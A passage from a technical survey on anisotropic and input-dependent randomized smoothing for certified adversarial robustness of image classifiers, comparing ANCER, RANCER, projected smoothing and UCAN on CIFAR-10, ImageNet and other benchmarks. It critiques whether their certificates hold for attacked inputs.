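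Uneven noise can also help against an attacker limited only by the ℓ2 length of the perturbation, if the system makes many predictions at once. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022) applies uneven noise to image segmentation, where a network labels every pixel. The method divides the image into a grid and smooths the labels in each cell with a different noise distribution, so each cell's labels have their own certified ellipsoid.

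Suppose an image has two halves, each with one label, and each label's certified ellipsoid has a half-axis of 1 for changes to its own half and 4 for changes to the other half. A perturbation of length 1 may change either label, but to change both it has to leave both ellipsoids, which requires a length of at least √(32/17) ≈ 1.37. Two certified balls of radius 1 would not rule out that a single perturbation just longer than 1 changes both labels.

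In the paper's experiments, localized smoothing gave a better trade-off between accuracy and robustness than uniform noise for the more accurate segmentation models. It had to sample from 15 noise distributions instead of one, and it helps only if each label depends mainly on nearby pixels.

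## Fitting the ellipsoid to each input

The ellipsoid theorem holds for any choice of the spreads σᵢ, but a badly chosen ellipsoid can guarantee less than a ball does. Eiras and colleagues therefore fit the spreads to each image. Their method, ANCER, extends Alfarra and colleagues' search for the best single σ. Like that search, it uses different noise for different images, so its certificates depend on a memory of stored regions.

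### How ANCER chooses the spreads

ANCER starts from σ\*, the best single noise level for the image, which certifies a ball of radius r\*. It then searches for the spreads σᵢ that maximize the proxy radius while keeping that ball inside the ellipsoid, which requires r times the smallest σᵢ to be at least r\*. As before, r is the size of the ellipsoid in units of the spreads, and it changes with the spreads because the vote shares depend on them.

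This problem is hard to solve directly, so Eiras and colleagues solve an easier one. They maximize

r · (σ₁σ₂…σ_d)^(1/d) + κ · r · min σᵢ,

with every σᵢ at least σ\*. The first term is the proxy radius. The second rewards a large inner ball, and κ sets its weight. The new condition is easy to enforce, because the search can simply reset any spread that drops below σ\*.

Solving the easier problem doesn't guarantee that the ellipsoid contains the ball. Suppose σ\* = 0.5 and r = 2, so the ball has radius 1, and doubling half of the spreads lowers r to 1.9. The proxy radius rises to 1.34, and with κ = 2 the whole objective rises from 3.0 to 3.2, but the inner ball's radius falls to 0.95. In the experiments on networks trained with Cohen and colleagues' method, the inner ball was at least as large as the balls from fixed noise and from the best single σ for 94% of ImageNet images and 83% of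 CIFAR-10 images. On CIFAR-10 networks trained with MACER, this was true of only half the images.

The search takes 100 steps of gradient ascent. Each step classifies 100 noisy copies of the input and averages the network's scores. The published code caps this average at 0.999, so once the average reaches that value, only more noise can raise the objective. The search uses these 10,000 copies only to choose the spreads. The ordinary certification procedure then estimates p_A from 100,000 new copies.

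ANCER keeps Σ diagonal because a full covariance matrix for an ImageNet image would take up about 90 gigabytes. Multiplying one noise vector by that matrix takes more arithmetic than passing the image through the network.

A diagonal Σ also simplifies the comparison with stored regions. ANCER first encloses each ellipsoid in a ball, and if the balls do not meet, the ellipsoids cannot either. Otherwise it uses a sharper test. Let a and b be the centres of the two ellipsoids, with half-axes αᵢ and βᵢ. A point inside both has a scaled squared distance of at most 1 from each centre, so any weighted average of the two distances is also at most 1. With weights t and 1 − t, the smallest value this average takes anywhere is

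Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² / (αᵢ²/t + βᵢ²/(1 − t)).

The ellipsoids are disjoint if the sum exceeds 1 for some t between 0 and 1. For rotated ellipsoids, the same test requires inverting a full matrix.

The memory matters even more for an ellipsoid than for a single σ. Súkeník and colleagues treat ANCER as the same kind of per-image optimization as the search for a single σ, and their argument about small changes in noise extends to it. If two noise distributions around the same CIFAR-10 image differ by 4% in every σᵢ, half of them up and half down at random, a classifier can distinguish them as easily as if all the spreads had dropped by 4%. So p_A can be 0.999 under one set of spreads and about one half under the other. For ImageNet, differences of 0.6% are enough. A search over thousands of spreads is unlikely to stay within these margins when an attacker changes the image.

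### The results of 2021

Eiras and colleagues tested ANCER on ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 networks for ImageNet, using 500 ImageNet images. The table gives certified accuracy at ordinary ℓ2 radii, which counts only the largest ball that fits inside each ellipsoid. The last column gives the average proxy radius.

| Data set and training | Noise | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | ACR | Proxy |
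|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Cohen | Fixed σ | 51% | 27% | 6% | 0.722 | 0.722 |
| CIFAR-10, Cohen | σ per image | 62% | 39% | 14% | 1.117 | 1.117 |
| CIFAR-10, Cohen | Ellipsoid | 77% | 53% | 17% | 1.449 | 1.772 |
| CIFAR-10, MACER | Fixed σ | 59% | 37% | 14% | 0.970 | 0.970 |
| CIFAR-10, MACER | σ per image | 66% | 40% | 9% | 1.007 | 1.007 |
| CIFAR-10, MACER | Ellipsoid | 67% | 34% | 11% | 1.136 | 1.481 |
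| ImageNet, Cohen | Fixed σ | 56% | 41% | 19% | 1.098 | 1.098 |
| ImageNet, Cohen | σ per image | 59% | 46% | 24% | 1.234 | 1.234 |
| ImageNet, Cohen | Ellipsoid | 70% | 62% | 42% | 1.810 | 1.981 |

All these figures use the best of several training noise levels at each radius, and the ACR is the area under that combined curve. No single network reaches this ACR. For example, with Salman and colleagues' training and fixed noise, the ACR on CIFAR-10 is 0.565 at σ = 1.0 and 0.834 when four noise levels are combined.

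ACR also doesn't show which radii the MACER gain comes from. Up to a radius of 2.5, the areas under the three curves are about 0.92 for fixed noise, 0.90 for σ per image and 0.88 for ellipsoids, so the whole increase in ACR comes from the 9% of images whose inner ball exceeds 2.5. The radii of these images must average about 5, and certifying a radius that large with 100,000 copies takes more noise than any of the networks was trained with. On the networks trained with Cohen and colleagues' method, by contrast, the gains extend to all radii.

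For ℓ1 perturbations, Eiras and colleagues used uniform noise on a box. On CIFAR-10, the ACR was 0.775 with fixed noise, 0.946 with one noise level per image and 0.980 with a box fitted to each image. The fitted boxes had an average proxy radius of 1.104. On ImageNet, the three ACRs were 0.683, 0.729 and 0.730. Fitting the box hardly changed the ordinary radius there, but the proxy radius doubled to 1.513.

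The likely reason is that uniform noise can't certify a radius larger than its half-width, even when the votes are unanimous. With fixed noise on ImageNet, correctly classified images already had an average radius of 0.88, and none reached 1.0. A larger majority could therefore add little, whereas Gaussian radii keep growing as p_A approaches 1. The search could still widen the box in directions that hardly affected the vote.

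Fitting the ellipsoid adds fairly little computing time. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image with ResNet-18 took 1.6 seconds with fixed noise, 1.8 with a separate σ for each image and 2.7 with an ellipsoid. For ImageNet the times were 109.5, 136 and 147 seconds. These figures exclude the extra time needed to search the memory as it grows with long use.

### Why the inner ball grew

ANCER maximizes the ellipsoid's volume, yet the balls inside its ellipsoids were larger than those from a search that maximizes the ball directly. Eiras and colleagues considered whether the search for a single σ had stopped too early or the uneven noise had produced larger majorities. They ran the single-σ search for another 100 steps on a CIFAR-10 network and compared the two factors of the radius, σ and r. The single σ had about the same distribution as ANCER's smallest σᵢ, but r was much larger for ANCER. They conclude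 that the fitted noise is better aligned with the decision boundary, which makes the smoothed classifier more confident.

The averages suggest that shape accounts for only part of the gain. On the ImageNet networks in the table, the average proxy radius of the ellipsoids is 9% above their average inner radius. About three quarters of the increase over the best single σ, from 1.234 to 1.981, comes from the larger inner ball, and the rest comes from the longer axes. Certified accuracy on ImageNet is 70% both at radius 0.5 and on unperturbed images, so practically no correctly classified image had a narrow majority.

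Another possible explanation is that the search works like an adversarial attack in reverse. On an ImageNet image, it adjusts 150,528 spreads, following the network's gradient to raise the score of the leading class. The pattern of strong and weak noise can itself push the network towards that class. The class does win a majority under this noise, so the certificate is valid for a system that keeps the noise fixed. But if an attacker changes the image enough to put a wrong class in the lead at the start, the same search will strengthen that class. No published experiment separates this effect from better alignment.

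Eiras and colleagues also tried to avoid input-dependent noise by averaging the fitted spreads over all images and using that average for every image. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with σ = 1.0, the averaged noise gave an ACR of 0.329, compared with 0.565 for ordinary noise and 0.871 for ellipsoids fitted to each image. They take this as confirmation that the boundary lies in different directions for different images. The test is not decisive, because they did not retrain the network for the averaged noise, and a few images with very large spreads may have raised the average. Still, the result does not support using ANCER without a memory.

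### Rotated ellipsoids

*RANCER* (2023) rotates the ellipsoid to follow boundaries that run diagonally to the pixel axes. It uses the eigenvectors of the Hessian of the network's loss as the ellipsoid's axes, then chooses the spread along each axis with a search like ANCER's. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves around the image.

The table gives its results on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network. The fixed-noise figures match a network trained with σ = 0.12, so they aren't comparable with the best-of-four figures above.

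| Noise | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | ACR | Proxy | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ | 56% | 1% | 0% | 0.27 | 0.27 | 4.2 |
| σ per image | 38% | 15% | 1% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4.9 |
| ANCER | 75% | 43% | 7% | 0.46 | 0.72 | 7.65 |
| *RANCER* | 81% | 48% | 11% | 0.53 | 0.80 | 19.1 |

Rotation adds about 0.07 to the ordinary radius and 0.08 to the proxy radius. It is unclear how much of this comes from knowing the curvature. ResNet-18 is piecewise linear, so with ten classes the Hessian of the usual cross-entropy loss has a rank of at most nine and determines at most nine of the 3,072 axes. The other eigenvectors have an eigenvalue of zero, so the computation can return any perpendicular directions for them. A comparison with randomly rotated axes would show how much the nine axes from the Hessian contribute.

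The paper recommends more noise in the directions where the loss curves most, on the grounds that these are the least robust. The ellipsoid formula implies the opposite, since more noise helps in directions where it loses few votes. The search sets the spreads in the main experiment, so this advice does little harm there. When the researchers used the Hessian's eigenvalues directly as spreads, the noise became too strong and the results got worse.

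*RANCER* also needs the memory, and each stored region now includes a full rotation matrix. At four bytes per entry, the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take about 380 gigabytes. Nine vectors per image would be enough if the noise had the same spread in all the directions that the Hessian leaves undetermined.

Labarbarie, Hajri and Arnaudon (2022), in *Riemannian data-dependent randomized smoothing for neural networks certification*, optimize the whole covariance matrix instead of taking its axes from the Hessian. An ordinary gradient step can produce a matrix that is not a valid covariance, with a negative variance in some direction. They therefore treat the covariance matrices as points in a curved space and move along its shortest paths, which never leave it. If C is the current matrix and Δ the step, the next matrix is

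C^(1/2) exp(C^(−1/2) Δ C^(−1/2)) C^(1/2),

where exp is the matrix exponential. The result does not depend on how the pixel axes are oriented.

Labarbarie and colleagues tested the method only on MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels. It covered more images than ANCER at almost all proxy radii, most clearly above 3. These curves are little use for judging ordinary radii, because they set κ to one millionth, compared with ANCER's default of 2, so their objective gave the inner ball almost no weight. The search also needs two million passes per image, from 20,000 noisy copies at each of 100 steps, and they expect ImageNet to be very challenging.

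Labarbarie and colleagues do not describe a memory. They assume that an attacker has to fool the smoothed classifier with the noise found for the original image. A deployed system would fit new noise to the attacked image, so their results are certificates only for a system that has access to the original image.

### One projection for every image

Projected smoothing needs no memory because it uses the same principal components and the same noise for every image. Pfrommer and colleagues criticize the memory scheme because the classifier changes after every input, making it unclear which classifier has been certified.

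On CIFAR-10, the projection lowered accuracy on unperturbed images from 87.8% to 85.8%. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos, it kept only 150 of 3,072 directions and lowered accuracy from 92.6% to 91.4%. With the projection, the median certified volume on SVHN corresponds to a proxy radius of 4.1, compared with 0.54 for ordinary smoothing and 0.65 for ANCER, again run without its memory.

Pfrommer and colleagues found that the certified radius in the retained directions was similar to the radius from ordinary smoothing, so the gain is entirely in volume. The guarantee against an attacker limited only by ℓ2 length is therefore about the same. Volume reflects that guarantee even less well on SVHN than on CIFAR-10, because the volume formula uses at most the first 0.024 of the certified radius on SVHN, compared with the first 0.073 on CIFAR-10.

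The certificate adds little computation, because checking whether a perturbation lies in the cylinder takes one projection. Computing a lower bound on the volume takes much more, because it requires solving an optimization problem for each image. This took 16 to 19 seconds per image, and the problem would not fit in memory for ImageNet.

### Universal asymmetric randomization

The largest reported gains by far come from UCAN, which Hong and colleagues published in October 2025. It sets a spread σᵢ and an offset μᵢ for every pixel value. The offset is a nonzero mean for the noise, so it shifts every noisy copy by the same amount. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing* had already allowed such offsets in 2022.

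UCAN has three ways of choosing the noise:

- **A fixed pattern** gives pixels more noise the further they lie from the centre of the image, with no offset.
- **A map for the data set** comes from a small network with a constant input, trained together with the classifier. It produces one set of spreads and offsets for all images.
- **A map for each image** comes from two small convolutional networks. One computes the offsets from the image, and the other computes the spreads from the image plus its offsets.

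Training rewards both correct classification under noise and large spreads σᵢ. It rewards a larger minimum σᵢ to increase the ordinary radius and a larger average σᵢ to increase the volume.

The fixed pattern and the map for the data set don't depend on the input, so their certificates are valid without a memory. The fixed pattern improved the ordinary radius slightly at best and did worse than uniform noise on CIFAR-10. The data-set map improved the radius modestly and the volume greatly. Hong and colleagues explain that training can protect important pixels by giving them less noise, but the smallest σᵢ then limits the radius.

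The main results all come from the map for each image. The next table gives certified accuracy at the largest radius reported for each data set. "Best earlier" is the highest figure for an earlier method in Hong and colleagues' own comparison.

| Data set | Radius | Best earlier | UCAN, ordinary radius | UCAN, proxy radius | Headline gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.25 | 40% | 97% | 94% | 142.5% |
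| CIFAR-10 | 2.25 | 23% | 65% | 57% | 182.6% |
| ImageNet | 3.5 | 19% | 38% | 42% | 121.1% |

The gains are relative, so 182.6% means an increase from 23% of images to 65%. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 gains compare ordinary radii, but the ImageNet gain compares UCAN's proxy radius with the ordinary radii of earlier methods. The ImageNet gain is 100% when UCAN is also measured by ordinary radius. An ellipsoid's ordinary radius never exceeds its proxy radius, so the higher figures for ordinary radius on MNIST and CIFAR-10 must come from separately trained systems.

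The choice of baselines also inflates UCAN's lead. On ImageNet, its relative lead is 34% at radius 3.0, where ANCER has a certified accuracy of 32%. At radius 3.5 no ANCER figure is listed, so UCAN is compared with a weaker method and its lead jumps to 100%. At radii from 0.5 to 1.5, UCAN's ordinary radius does worse than ANCER on ImageNet, for example 58% against 62% at radius 1.0. On CIFAR-10, the ANCER figures of 67% at radius 0.5 and 34% at 1.0 are for MACER networks, although Eiras and colleagues reported 77% and 53% for their best networks.

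### UCAN's proof and its offsets

A more serious problem is that the certificates for the per-image map do not apply to the system that makes the predictions. The theorem assumes that every perturbed version of x gets the spreads and offsets computed from x itself. Hong and colleagues argue that this removes the need for a memory, because certification always concerns the clean input. But their prediction procedure computes the spreads and offsets from the image it receives, so an attacked image x + δ does not get those computed from x. Ordinary smoothing uses the same classifier for every image, and only the radius depends on the clean image. The proof by Sun and colleagues requires the noise distribution to stay constant within the certified region, but nothing in UCAN ensures this.

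The offsets make it easy to construct a false certificate. Suppose that the offset equals the image itself, so that μ(x) = x, and that every σᵢ is 1. The base classifier then receives 2x plus noise. If p_A = 0.99, UCAN certifies a radius of 2.33. But when an attacker adds δ to the image, the offset also changes by δ, so the base classifier receives 2x + 2δ plus noise. Doubling the input has the same effect as halving the noise, so this is equivalent to ordinary smoothing with σ = 0.5, whose certified radius is 1.16. If the decision boundary is flat, the prediction changes at 1.16, which is half the radius UCAN certifies.

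The reported figures suggest that the trained networks do something similar. The experiments cap every σᵢ at 1. UCAN certified 47% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ1 radius of 3.5 with Gaussian noise. With 100,000 noisy copies, the largest radius that can be certified is 3.81 times the smallest σᵢ. For the certified images, every σᵢ must therefore lie between 0.92 and 1, so the noise is nearly the same in all directions and uneven spreads can't explain the gain.

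Ordinary noise of this strength destroys much of the image. At σ = 1, the denoiser and classifier that Sun and colleagues used labelled 48.0% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 images correctly, while UCAN labelled 85% correctly. The offsets probably explain the difference. Hong and colleagues observe that the generator produces large offsets to compensate for the strong noise, and that the object stays recognizable.

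Generating the maps takes almost no time. Certifying an ImageNet image took 27.43 seconds, compared with 27.09 for ordinary smoothing. A valid version would take longer. ANCER's memory could make the certificates consistent with one another, but the answers would then depend on the order of the inputs. The smoothed selector of Sun and colleagues works because it chooses among a few noise levels, and it could not keep thousands of continuously varying numbers constant.

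### Which figures are comparable

The next table lists each method's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the number of noise parameters it sets for each image. The comparison is rough because the networks differ. The rows for fixed noise, σ per image and ANCER come from Eiras and colleagues and use the best of four networks at each radius.

| Method | Parameters chosen per image | Basis of the guarantee | Radius 0.5 | Radius 2.0 |
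|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed noise | 0 | Same noise everywhere | 51% | 6% |
| Jeong and Shin's cascade | 1, from a few levels | Certified choice of level | 39.2% | 5.3% |
| Sun and colleagues' dual smoothing | 1, from a few levels | Certified choice of level | 45.3% | 6.7% |
| σ per image | 1, from a continuous range | Stored regions | 62% | 14% |
| ANCER | 3,072 | Stored regions | 77% | 17% |
| UCAN, map for each image | 6,144 | None for attacked inputs | 81% | 68% |

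The methods that are valid without a memory report accuracy close to that of fixed noise, even though two of them, the cascade and dual smoothing, use a stronger base classifier. Reported accuracy rises with the number of parameters a method can fit to each image, but the large increases appear only in methods whose proof depends on stored regions or does not cover the attacked image.
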